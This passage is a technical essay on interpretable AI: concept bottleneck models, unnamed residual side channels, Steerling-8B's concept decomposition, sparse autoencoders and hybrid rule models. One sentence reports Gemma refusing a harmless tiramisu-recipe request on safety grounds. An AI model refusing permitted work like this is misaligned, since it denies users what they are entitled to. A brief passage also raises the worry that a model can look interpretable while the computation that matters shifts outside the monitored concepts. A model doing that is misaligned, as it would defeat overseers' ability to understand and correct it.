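If a word's similarity to the residual is ρ, adding that word leaves 1 − ρ² of the residual's squared length. A word with a similarity of 0.3 leaves 91%. If each later word has the same similarity to what remains, the search needs 25 words to bring the squared length below 10% of its original value. So when no word matches the gap well, the search returns a long list of weakly matching words.

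For the yellow-breasted chat, a songbird, the search proposed "tree" from one list and "melodious song" from another, though a photograph can't show a song. The search compares weights with words and takes the nearest word, however far away it is. Because it uses the absolute similarity, it can pick a word that counts against the class. Tan and colleagues think the search returns more varied phrases when the directions for visual features are not accurate enough. They suggest such results could inspire experts, but they don't report how accurate the model is with the discovered words.

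In another of their experiments, OpenCBM recognised 50% of the yellow-breasted chats with three phrases per species and 94.4% with five. But all 200 species received two more phrases, and those the model could now use to recognise a chat included "medium-sized sparrow" and "legs are covered in black hair". When phrases were drawn at random from a list with 50 per species, accuracy was 44.1% with 5% of the list and 82.9% with 20%, close to the full classifier's 83.3%. Like the vocabularies of random words, the phrases can together encode the image features, whatever each one means.

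The reptile example shows two ways a search can go wrong. Suppose the candidate list lacks "scales" but contains "rock", and that in group C, 80 of the 110 reptiles and 20 of the 90 mammals are sitting on rocks. Adding a perfect rock detector would raise correct answers in that group from 110 to 150, and overall accuracy from 88.5% to 92.5%. The name "rock" would be right, but the vocabulary would still lack "scales", and the gain would disappear if the animals were on grass.

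If the new direction does detect scales and "rock" is merely the nearest word, the model is more accurate, but corrections become dangerous. A user who sees "rock" marked "yes" for a tortoise on a lawn will change it to "no", and the answer will switch from reptile to mammal. To rule this out, a developer has to check whether someone who knows only the name can predict which new images activate the feature.

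### Selecting features first and naming them later

*AnyBottle*, from October 2026, starts with features from a sparse autoencoder instead of words. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a large pool of features, only a few of which are active at once. For images, the pool has 8,192 features, with about 12 active in each small patch. A black-box "teacher" predicts the label from the activations of the same image network, and a linear "student" has to match the teacher's predictions with as few features as possible.

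Each round adds one feature to the student:

1. A linear formula predicts the teacher's outputs from the features selected so far. The errors that remain form a table R, with one row per input. The method takes the 200 inputs with the largest errors.
2. In each of these images, it looks for blind spots, which are patches that matter to the teacher's output but not to the student's.
3. It collects the features that are active in the blind spots, drops those found in fewer than three images, and shortlists up to 30 that are strong and widespread.
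4. It adds the feature with the highest score, s_j = ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖, where c_j lists the activations of feature j on all inputs. A high score means that the feature is active in a pattern that matches the remaining errors.

The student is then retrained, and the rounds continue until it is about as accurate as the teacher or stops improving. On Imagenette, a set of everyday images in ten classes, round 11 added a feature for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws. Round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

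A last training stage lets the model use fewer features on easy inputs. In each step, the label predictor receives only the first few features selected, and how many it receives varies at random. The predictor learns to work with any number of features, so at test time the model can add them one by one until a class is probable enough. The model needed two features to pass 90% probability on a photograph of a gorilla, and three on a photograph of a boxer dog. On a photograph of a polar bear, it needed five to pass 50% and 14 to pass 95%.

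The table gives averages over three training runs. Accuracy counts every class equally. The consistency score measures the similarity in meaning between the image regions that most activate a feature, and higher is better.

| Images | Classes | Features selected | Accuracy relative to teacher, in points | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images (Imagenette) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 | 0.44 |
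| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 | 0.34 |
| Vehicles and machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 | 0.40 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 | 0.27 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 | 0.29 |

*AnyBottle* also compares its features with those of four earlier annotation-free methods, including the one by Shang and colleagues. Measured on whole images, its features were more consistent in 22 of 24 comparisons, and it used fewer features on all but one dataset.

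The most informative comparison is with random selection from the same pool. On the five datasets other than skin lesions, random selection and the full method both ended about 0.1 points below the teacher on average. But random selection needed 192 features instead of 85, and their consistency averaged 0.29 instead of 0.38. On skin lesions, random selection fell 11.7 points short. So on most of these tasks, the careful search produced a shorter and more coherent list with about the same accuracy.

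The method also works on text. With about 94 features it sorted news articles into four topics with 90.4% accuracy, and with 100 it identified the role of sentences in medical abstracts with 76.0% accuracy. Both figures are within 0.2 percentage points of the teacher's. When the teacher was a small language model that did little better than guessing on the medical sentences, the student reached only 43.8%, while a linear predictor on the whole pool reached 70.9%. A weak teacher is a poor guide to what is missing. A teacher that relies on a misleading background will pass that reliance on to the student, and no teacher can help the search find a feature that isn't in the pool.

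The method selects features before they have names. An automated agent then studies the images that activate a feature most and proposes a label. It can test its guesses by generating or editing images, for example by changing an object's colour. The predictor receives only the activations, so shuffling the labels would not change its answers. *AnyBottle* recommends that a person check the names, although the experiments did not require it. The selected features can be named, but they do not become concepts that people can correct until someone has confirmed that the names fit.

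At least one consistent feature probably has a name that is too specific. The agent labelled an Imagenette feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the images that activate it show handles that look more like chainsaw parts.

For text, there is a numerical test of the descriptions. A language model reads the documents that activate a feature most and describes the pattern in one sentence. Given only that sentence, the model then predicts how active the feature is on 20 other documents. The average correlation with the true activations was 0.47 for news and 0.53 for medical sentences. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for about a quarter of the variation, so someone who relied on the descriptions would often be wrong about when a feature is active. (Some of the shortfall may come from the language model that made the predictions.)

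### Can people learn a concept they have no word for?

In chess, there is some evidence that they can. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They started from positions in which two versions of the program, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero's search provides the line of play it chose and several worse lines. A concept is a direction v in the network's activations that satisfies

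v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t

where z_t⁺ are the activations along the chosen line and z_t⁻ those along a worse one. The concept is thus at least as strongly present throughout the better plan. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) Many directions satisfy these conditions, and the method picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves most of its entries at zero.

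Most of the resulting directions were useless, and Schut and colleagues filtered them in two steps. They first checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples. This version chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They trained it on positions that illustrate the concept, then tested it on new ones. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less, so the earlier version had learned more than general chess skill. This step removed 97.6% of the directions.

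The second step tested novelty by comparing how well each direction could be rebuilt from the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and on the same number from human games. Schut and colleagues kept the directions that were rebuilt better from AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1% of those left after the first step. Only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both steps. A concept that players know but rarely show in the sampled games could also pass, so "novel" here does not necessarily mean unknown to players.

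Four of the world's best grandmasters, who have all held a world title, then tried to find the right moves in positions that illustrate the concepts. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its moves in example positions. In one position, most players would continue their attack by capturing with a rook, while AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Judging by their comments, the grandmasters also understood such plans.

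The study shows that people can sometimes learn a concept without a name for it. Schut and colleagues deliberately coined no new words and relied on the players to generalise from examples. But the study had only four players, all exceptional learners, and a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate learning a concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Finding a good move is also a different skill from judging whether a concept is present, which is what someone has to do to correct a concept bottleneck model.

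In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should invent words for machine concepts that have no name. A familiar word encourages people to assume that a machine's concept is the same as theirs. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded people that the unit may differ from human ideas of sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer description in existing words may always be possible, but argue that people can't combine paragraphs as easily as they turn "house" into "houseboat".

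To show how this could work, they added new words to Gemma, a language model from Google. They trained only the list of numbers that represents each word, using pairs of better and worse responses, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Two of the words taught the model a human concept:

- One stood for keeping to a requested length. Ordinary requests for 400–600 or 600–1,000 words never produced a response of the right length in the test, while many responses to the new word did.
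- The other stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma mostly said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of finding the right one. The new word raised that chance considerably.

The third word was meant to give people a name for one of the model's concepts. Gemma scored its own responses out of 5, and the researchers trained a word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma then gave an average score of 3.8 to responses requested as "extremely good" in this sense and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not good" (50 responses each). When asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often the responses it had scored lowest.

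This shows that the word influences the model and can be combined with "not", even though training never included the negation. The work had no human participants, so it can't show that people learned what Gemma considers good. Hewitt and colleagues point out that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

A test like the one Schut and colleagues gave their student network could settle whether an invented word belongs in a concept vocabulary. A developer would show people examples with and without the feature and ask them to sort new ones. If the people agreed with one another and with the detector, they could use the feature as a concept under any name. If they didn't, the new word would only be a label for an unnamed feature.

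### Names that are too broad, too narrow or too many

Hewitt and colleagues also argue that words stay in use when they are general enough to be useful in many situations and specific enough to be informative. Discovered features are often too general or too specific. On the vehicles and machines, *AnyBottle* found a feature that its agent named "vehicles / means of transportation", which barely narrows down which of the 15 classes is in the picture. Shang and colleagues give examples that are too specific, such as "long, thin tool with a wooden handle", which describes one kind of object so closely that other classes can hardly share it.

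Discovery can also produce more names than anyone will read. Classifying the skin lesions into seven classes took 447 features, and reaching even 90% of the model's own accuracy took 135. A dermatologist can't check that many values for each patient, so the list offers little more control than a side channel, even if every name is right.

The skin lesions also show that some features are hard to name. One had the label "pale normal skin with fine light micro-texture", but the images that activated it varied considerably. A better name may not exist, because the feature may combine several properties that people would never group together. In such cases, OpenCBM lets the user add the words that fit and leave the rest of the residual in place but unnamed, to preserve the classifier's accuracy. The developer can then switch off that remainder, as with the SIS, and count how many answers still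 depend on it.

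## How do language models divide named from unnamed features?

The skin-lesion classifier in the previous section chooses among seven answers. A language model chooses each token, or piece of text, from a list of about 100,000, and makes hundreds of these choices to write a page. Each choice has its own correct answer, so the condition for a complete vocabulary, I(Y;X|C) = 0, would have to hold at every position in the text. If a passage is about Mediterranean cuisine, "olive" is more likely than "piston", but the next word could still be "olive", "the" or "with". A complete vocabulary would therefore have to cover grammar and spelling as well as topics.

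One response is to narrow the task. Sun and colleagues built concept bottleneck large language models (CB-LLMs), which place unsupervised neurons beside a layer of named concepts, much like the extra units in a hybrid CBM. ChatGPT supplied the concepts for sets of film reviews, Yelp reviews and news articles. The news concepts include world, sport, business and technology. A developer can check whether such a list is enough to sort articles by topic, but not whether it is enough to write an article. The unsupervised neurons are meant to cover what writing requires beyond the named concepts.

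The most ambitious attempt to name the features of a general language model is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes its design and training. The company's own staff produced all the Steerling-8B results in this section.

### Building a vocabulary for open text

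Guide Labs found no existing concept list that suited its purpose. Lists like those of Sun and colleagues were too narrow, and a dictionary of 40,000 common words could not express topics that take several sentences to develop. The company therefore built Atlas, a system that creates a vocabulary from the training text:

1. Atlas splits 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. A language model gives every chunk 10 to 15 short tags, covering topic, purpose and tone.
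2. It groups the 14 million different tags by meaning, drops incoherent groups, merges near-duplicates and names the rest. This leaves 33,732 concepts.
3. It trains a smaller model to recognise these concepts and uses it to label about 11 billion chunks.

Nine annotators read lists of words that are unusually frequent in chunks with a given concept and had to name what the words had in common. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and found the list incoherent in 17%. In a second test, on 34 concepts, annotators who did not know where the names came from rated Atlas's names 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names that people had written.

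The test shows that many of the names fit the words they summarise. It doesn't measure whether the list is complete, and Guide Labs doesn't claim that it is. The model has two other places for information missing from the list.

### Three parts that add up to the hidden state

An ordinary language model turns the text into a list of numbers for each position, called the hidden state h. A final linear layer converts h into a score for every token, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Steerling-8B splits h, which has 4,096 numbers, just before that final layer:

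h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

- k̂ is the part from the named concepts. A detector estimates the probability of each concept at this position, and the model adds up the concepts' learned directions, weighted by those probabilities.
- û is the same kind of sum over 101,196 further directions, for which training provided no labels. Guide Labs calls them unknown or discovered concepts. In the terms used here they are unnamed features until someone has confirmed a name for them.
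- ε is the residual, which is whatever remains: ε = h − k̂ − û.

Because the final layer is linear, it can process the three parts separately. The logit of token y is

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the final layer's list of weights for that token. The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. Suppose that the text so far is "She dressed the salad with olive". For the token "oil", the named concepts might contribute 4 points, the discovered ones 2 and the residual 1, for a logit of 7. If "Mediterranean cuisine" has a probability of 0.8 and its direction is worth 2.5 points for "oil", that concept accounts for 2 of the 4 points.

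This decomposition is exact for any k̂ and û, even random ones, because the residual makes up the difference. With the residual included, h̄ equals h, so the model makes the same predictions as an ordinary network with the same hidden state. In a strict bottleneck, by contrast, the concepts limit what can reach the output. Here, only training can make the named part account for much of the prediction.

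The split also comes after all 32 of the network's layers have run, so the concepts describe the result of the computation rather than the steps that led to it. For example, "Mediterranean cuisine" may be active because the layers have already predicted "oil".

### How training fills each part

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It learns to fill in hidden tokens rather than write strictly from left to right, and it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Its main loss measures how well it predicts the hidden tokens from h̄, and three other losses shape the parts.

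The concept loss compares the detector with Atlas's labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so training first combines the detector's probabilities k_t at the individual positions:

k_chunk = 1 − Π (1 − k_t)

This is the probability that the concept occurs at least once, if the positions are independent. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a later edition of the same report, specifies that the product runs only over the hidden tokens. The formula can detect a concept without locating it. For example, a probability of 1% at each of 100 positions gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, for the chunk.

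Missing labels are another weakness. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a missing label as "unknown" rather than "absent". But the loss penalises the detector for any probability it gives to an unlabeled concept, so when Atlas misses a concept, the model learns to miss it too. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that, on held-out text, the detectors distinguish chunks that contain a concept from those that don't with an AUC of 96.2%.

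The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to supply the part of h that the true named concepts leave out. It is the squared distance between û and h − k̂_true, where k̂_true is the sum of the directions of the labeled concepts. If the discovered concepts supplied that part perfectly and the detectors were right, the residual would be zero.

The independence loss penalises correlation between k̂ and û to discourage the discovered concepts from repeating the named ones. Like the correlation penalty that did little in the image models of Zabounidis and colleagues, it covers only linear relationships. In Steerling-8B, even the linear overlap grew. It stayed near zero for the first two thirds of the main training run, then rose sharply to 1.9 by the end. A shorter second run, which Guide Labs calls mid-training, reduced it only to about 1.5.

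Two more techniques limit how much the model can depend on unlabeled information. The first is dropout on the residual, set to 10% in the main run and 30% in mid-training. Both rates are well below the 80% recommended for the image model CREAM.

The second device replaces the detector's output with the true concepts during part of training. Otherwise the loss on the hidden tokens can cause leakage in the concept values. Guide Labs compared two schedules on models with about a billion parameters. One kept using the true concepts half the time, and the other phased them out completely. Both models performed equally well on text. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well each concept's name matched the tokens the concept promotes most. The score was about 3.7 when training kept using the true concepts and 2.6 when it phased them out.

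A language model can lose the meaning of its concepts without performing any worse, as the image models did. Steerling-8B used the true concepts half the time until the end of the main run and phased them out only in mid-training. Its score held at 3.77, which suggests that concepts are less likely to lose their meaning once it is settled.

### What the discovered concepts contain

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names discovered concepts by multiplying each concept's direction by the weights of the final layer and listing the tokens with the highest scores. If the list has an obvious theme, the theme becomes the name. The results include concepts for British spelling, numbers written as words, "you" in six languages and broken characters.

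The method finds useful gaps in the vocabulary, such as broken characters, which few people would have listed as a concept in advance. But a concept's top tokens only show what it makes the model more likely to write, and don't show when it is active. A direction that promotes "colour" and "favourite" could respond to British authors, British topics or an earlier British spelling. A person would have to know which of these it responds to in order to correct it.

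The discovered concepts also score somewhat lower on coherence, which Guide Labs computes from the model's internal directions. Most fall between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the named concepts. However, a language model that judged the top tokens rated both groups about equally crisp.

### How much of a prediction the concepts carry

To measure how much the model relies on its concepts, Guide Labs adds up the sizes of the three terms, ignoring their signs, and computes the share that does not come from the residual:

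concept contribution = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The average was 85.1% after the main run and 87.6% after mid-training, which left 12.4% for the residual. In the olive oil example, the figure is 6/7, or 86%.

The numerator combines the contributions of named and discovered concepts. If the named ones contributed nothing to "oil" and the discovered ones contributed 6 points, the result would still be 86%. The published average is therefore only an upper limit on the named concepts' share. The discovered concepts' share could be large, since there are three times as many of them as named concepts and they are trained to supply everything the labels leave out.

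The measure also covers only one token at a time, whereas the model's prediction depends on differences between tokens. Suppose the competing token "tree" gets the same 4 and 2 points from the concepts, but −1 from the residual. Its logit is 5, and its concept contribution is also 86%. The logit for "oil" is 2 points higher, which makes "oil" about seven times as likely as "tree". That difference comes entirely from the residual. A more informative figure would be the share of the logit difference between the two most likely tokens that comes from named concepts.

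### Removing the residual

When Guide Labs switched off the residual in the trained model, scores on several standard benchmarks changed only slightly, so the model's answers to those questions depend little on the residual. However, these benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice, and a model can keep ranking four given answers in the same order while its free writing changes a good deal. Applying the Sidechannel Independence Score to each generated token would reveal such changes. Switching off both the residual and the discovered concepts would show what the named concepts can do alone.

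When a model with about a billion parameters was trained without a residual from the start, however, its prediction loss was clearly worse throughout training than that of a model with one. On HellaSwag, which asks which of four options most plausibly continues a short passage, its accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the model with a residual and 25% for guessing. Guide Labs therefore kept the residual.

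The result is surprising because an earlier version of the design, by Ismail and colleagues, had no residual. It fed only k̂ + û to the final layer, yet models with and without concepts had almost the same learning curves. A change made to save memory may explain part of the difference. In Steerling-8B, the directions of all 101,196 discovered concepts are combinations of 256 basic directions, so however many concepts are active, their sum can vary in at most 256 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions. The named concepts contribute in other dimensions, but only in the amounts their detectors set, so the residual has to supply the rest. In another small test, this compression lowered the concept contribution from about 90% to about 80%.

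The two removal tests are compatible, because a residual can be important while a model is learning and matter much less for multiple-choice questions afterwards. But the second test shows that 134,928 concepts were not an adequate substitute for a general-purpose residual, even though three quarters of them were free to learn anything useful.

### What the design costs in performance

The table compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size released between 2023 and early 2025. The first average covers seven benchmarks, and the second leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

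| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven benchmarks | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

Guide Labs says these results are within about 10% of the other models' on average, which is roughly right for the mean of the six, but OLMo 2 is almost 16 points ahead. Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, where it scores 44.4 and they score 13.1 and 17.4. It scored 14.0 on GSM8K before mid-training, which added a large amount of mathematics text, so its lead over those two models probably reflects its training data more than its design.

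Comparing different companies' models can't isolate how much the concept module hurts performance. To measure that, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the module, using both left-to-right and diffusion designs. The models with the module had slightly higher loss at the same compute, and the gap did not grow with model size. This is better evidence that the module hurts performance only modestly, but these models were trained with at most 1/250 of Steerling-8B's compute. The smallest were also at an unusual disadvantage because the concept module made up most of their parameters. Comparing Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model without the module would measure the effect more directly.

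### Do the labels drive the model's behaviour?

Soon after the release, simulus, a user of the forum LessWrong, objected in the post *simulus shortform* that training on labeled concepts could make a model look interpretable even though the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The same worry applies to training on any measure of a model's internal workings, since training can satisfy the measure while the computation that matters moves to parts of the model the measure doesn't cover. In Steerling-8B, those parts would be the discovered concepts and the residual.

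Someone raised the same objection on Hacker News, where Guide Labs' co-founder, adebayoj, was answering questions. He had not replied to it as of the day after the release. He told other commenters that users can change what the model writes by turning concepts up or down.

The design rules out the literal version of the objection, that the concept values have no effect on the output. If someone raises the value of a named concept by Δ and leaves the other parts alone, the logit of token y changes by exactly Δ times K·W_y, where K is the concept's direction. The residual has to stay at its old value, because recalculating it as h − k̂ − û would cancel the change. The effect may still be too small to matter, or may not fit the concept's name.

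Guide Labs similarly distinguishes causal from semantic faithfulness. If a value responds to sports but also carries hidden information about gender, its computed effect on the output can be exactly right even though the name "sports" describes only part of the information it carries.

The best evidence on both questions comes from steering, which means pushing the model towards a concept while it writes. Guide Labs tested steering on 72 random concepts by adding each concept's direction to the hidden state in several of the network's layers. A language model then scored the text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low.

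| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after the main run | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt, after the main run | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brought the concept into the text more strongly than a prompt did, so the directions do affect what the model writes. But steering made the writing worse, and its combined score only matched that of prompting. After the main run, roughly a third of the concepts never became active in the model's own detectors, however strong the steering. Guide Labs attributes this to the model never having encountered such steering in training.

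Mid-training therefore included short phases that trained the model to activate the pushed concept and favor words associated with it. This makes the later scores weaker evidence of how the model uses its concepts when nobody intervenes. A model can learn to produce words about finance when its finance concept is pushed and still rely on something else when it writes about finance without a push.

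A concept's direction can affect words unrelated to its name. When Guide Labs subtracted the direction for "academic and commercial publishing", words such as "Publisher" became less likely, as intended, but "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the direction had been lowering their scores. The company now subtracts only the positive part of a concept's effect, so suppressing a concept no longer makes unrelated words more likely. In normal use, the concept still lowers those words' scores.

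### Sparse autoencoders and the error they leave

Most language models have no concept layer, so researchers who want to read their hidden states have to divide them up after training. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that supplied AnyBottle's features for images. For a language model, it rewrites a list of activations x as

x = b + Σ f_i d_i + e

Each d_i is a learned direction, f_i is the strength of that feature for this token, and b is a constant. Training keeps the error e small and allows only a few strengths to be above zero. The language model stays unchanged.

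The features start without names, as in AnyBottle, but the error e would remain even if someone named them all. It plays the same role as Steerling-8B's residual, and researchers also compute it by subtraction. The obvious test is to run the language model on the reconstruction alone, which corresponds to switching off a side channel, and measure how much worse its predictions get.

The size of the error is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose the activations just before the final layer have a squared length of 100 and the error has a squared length of 10, so the features account for 90% and the error's length is √10, or about 3.2. If the error points along the difference between two tokens' output weights, and that difference has length 1, the error shifts the gap between their logits by 3.2 and changes their relative odds by a factor of about 24. If the error is at right angles to that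 difference, it doesn't affect the choice between the two tokens.

Researchers who trace circuits, the chains of features that lead to a particular output, therefore can't discard the error. Without it, the activations would differ from the original model's, and the circuit might explain an answer that the model didn't give. Researchers instead include the error in the diagram as an "error node", which has a measured influence on later features and on the output but no description. This makes the error node an explicit side channel. If most of the influence on an answer passes through error nodes, the named features in the diagram don't explain that answer, even if they seem to.

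Larger autoencoders reconstruct activations better, and Guide Labs notes that the improvement follows a regular curve. But a smaller reconstruction error doesn't show that the autoencoder's features are the ones the model uses, because even a simple activation can be divided in many ways. For instance, the point (1, 1) can be reached by one step along each of two axes or by a single longer step along the diagonal between them.

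Autoencoders trained on the same model learn different features when they start from different random values. Guide Labs also cites a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues, in which autoencoders with random components did as well as fully trained ones on two common tests. One test involves predicting a property of the text from a few features, and the other involves changing the model's output by editing features. The result is similar to the one for CBMs that were accurate with random concepts. Success on these tests therefore can't establish that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

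Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues for building concepts in from the start, because researchers who analyze a model after training may look for concepts it never had. Built-in concepts give everyone who examines Steerling-8B the same list, with names that existed before the model did. The discovered concepts lack this advantage because training produced them without labels, so they have to be named afterwards, as an autoencoder's features do.

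## When should a model fall back, stay with its concepts or ask a person?

Steerling-8B adds its residual to the score of every token, whether or not the named concepts would have been enough. A classifier with a separate fallback can instead answer from its concepts where they suffice, use the fallback where they don't, and pass an input to a person when neither is good enough. The best choice depends on how accurate each option is, how much the developer objects to opaque answers, and how much people's time costs.

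### Comparing expected losses

The following comparison is an illustration with invented prices. It takes a group of inputs with the same concept values and counts each mistake as a loss of 1. The expected loss per input is:

- 1 − p_c for an answer from the concepts alone
- 1 − p_b + k for an answer from the black-box fallback
- 1 − p_h + h for an answer from a person

The three values of p are the accuracies of the concepts, the fallback and the person on that group. k is the number of extra mistakes the developer would accept to avoid one opaque answer, and h is the number they would accept to save the person's time on one answer. With k = 0.1, for example, the developer would accept one extra mistake to avoid ten opaque answers.

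The table applies this to the reptile example, with a person who is right 99% of the time and h = 0.5.

| Group | Concepts only | Fallback, k = 0.1 | Fallback, k = 0.4 | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model should stay with its concepts for groups A and B whether the penalty for using the fallback, k, is 0.1 or 0.4, because the black box is hardly any better there. In group C the black box is right 92% of the time and the concepts 55%, so the fallback is worth using if k is below the difference, 0.37. The model should therefore use it for group C at k = 0.1 but not at k = 0.4.

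Sending only group C to the fallback gives 95.9% accuracy, and 80% of the answers use concepts alone. At k = 0.1, the total loss for the 1,000 animals is 61, from 41 mistakes and a penalty of 20 for the 200 opaque answers. The loss would be 115 with only the concepts and 140 with the black box for every animal, even though the black box makes one fewer mistake than the combination.

The accuracies are estimates. With 200 animals, the difference of 0.37 has a margin of error of up to 0.09, so a developer whose k is close to 0.37 can't tell which option is better. In practice, some mistakes are also more serious than others.

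Higher stakes favour asking a person. If mistakes become ten times as harmful and the objection to opaque answers grows in proportion, k stays the same, but the person's time matters less relative to a mistake, so h falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Asking a person then has a loss of 0.06, which is lower than the fallback's loss for group C even at k = 0. For groups A and B, the model should still stay with its concepts.

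### Readable rules backed by a black box

Hybrid interpretable models make this kind of choice for tabular data. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, start from a trained black box and look for the part of the data where a simpler model would do as well. Their Hybrid Rule Set checks each input against a set of rules for "yes", then a set for "no", and uses the black box if no rule applies. The method needs only the black box's predictions, so a company can use it without seeing how a supplier's model works.

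Training balances mistakes, the number of conditions in the rules, and transparency, which is the share of inputs that the rules handle. Without a penalty for conditions, the method would favour long rules that each fit only a few training examples.

Wang and Lin call the curve of accuracy against transparency an efficient frontier. It runs from the black box alone, at 0% transparency, to the readable model alone, at 100%. In the reptile example, accuracy falls only from 96% to 95.9% as transparency rises to 80%, and then to 88.5% when the concepts also handle group C.

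Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, give developers more control over this curve. Earlier methods searched for rules partly at random and often missed the transparency a developer wanted. Their method, HybridCORELS, searches systematically for the rule list with the lowest value of

share of mistakes + λ × number of rules + β × share of inputs sent to the black box

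among the lists that reach a required transparency. The weight β has the same role as k. Ferry and colleagues make it so small that it only breaks ties, so the developer sets the required transparency instead of a price.

HybridCORELS comes in two versions. One trains the black box first, so that the rules can handle inputs it gets wrong. The other finds the rules first, then trains the black box with extra weight on the inputs the rules don't cover. This weighting improved the black box's accuracy on those inputs by up to 2.3 points.

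On two sets of US census data, one about income and one about employment, HybridCORELS handled about 70% of people with rules and was as accurate as the black box alone. The table shows four hybrids for the employment data, which covers 203,358 people in Texas. Pan and colleagues published the Companion Rule List method in 2020.

| Method | Rules | Transparency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Rule Set | 2 | 64.3% | 72.8% |
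| Companion Rule List | 5 | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, black box first | 4 | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, rules first | 6 | 70.1% | 74.0% |

These figures are slightly inflated because Ferry and colleagues chose the examples for their accuracy on the test data. The rules are easy to read but open to objection. For example, all four hybrids predict that older women do not have a job, and the Hybrid Rule Set predicts the same for older men.

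On COMPAS, a dataset about whether offenders in Florida commit another crime within two years, a hybrid model was more accurate than its black box alone. The hybrid first applied three rules about age and earlier crimes, then passed the remaining cases to a random forest, a black box made of many decision trees. The rules handled 42.7% of the cases, and the hybrid's overall accuracy was 68.1%. Ferry and colleagues attribute such gains to less overfitting, because a simple rule is less able than a complex model to fit accidents of the training data. They also derive a bound on the error that is tightest at an intermediate transparency, but warn that it is too loose to identify the best transparency in practice.

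All these rules use named columns, such as age or disability, so they need no concept detectors. The 70% figure therefore doesn't carry over to images, where a rule can fail because the model misjudges a concept.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, credits Ferry and colleagues with a unified treatment of these models. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) adds a fairness limit to both versions of HybridCORELS, so each rule list must meet that limit as well as the required transparency. This may matter in the reptile example, where with a fallback for group C, 85% of the mammals but only 73% of the reptiles get an answer based on concepts alone.

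### Abstaining and asking for help

A model can also decline to answer. Its coverage is then the share of inputs it answers, and its selective accuracy is its accuracy on those inputs. If the reptile model declines to answer on group C, its coverage is 80% and its selective accuracy is 96.9%.

Abstaining is useful only if someone else can do better. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a CBM to take the person's accuracy into account. The concept detectors and the label predictor each have an extra output that means "ask a person". Each of the model's own mistakes adds a penalty of 1. Asking adds a penalty of λ, plus another 1 if the person is wrong, so the average penalty for asking is h + 1 − p_h, with λ in the role of h.

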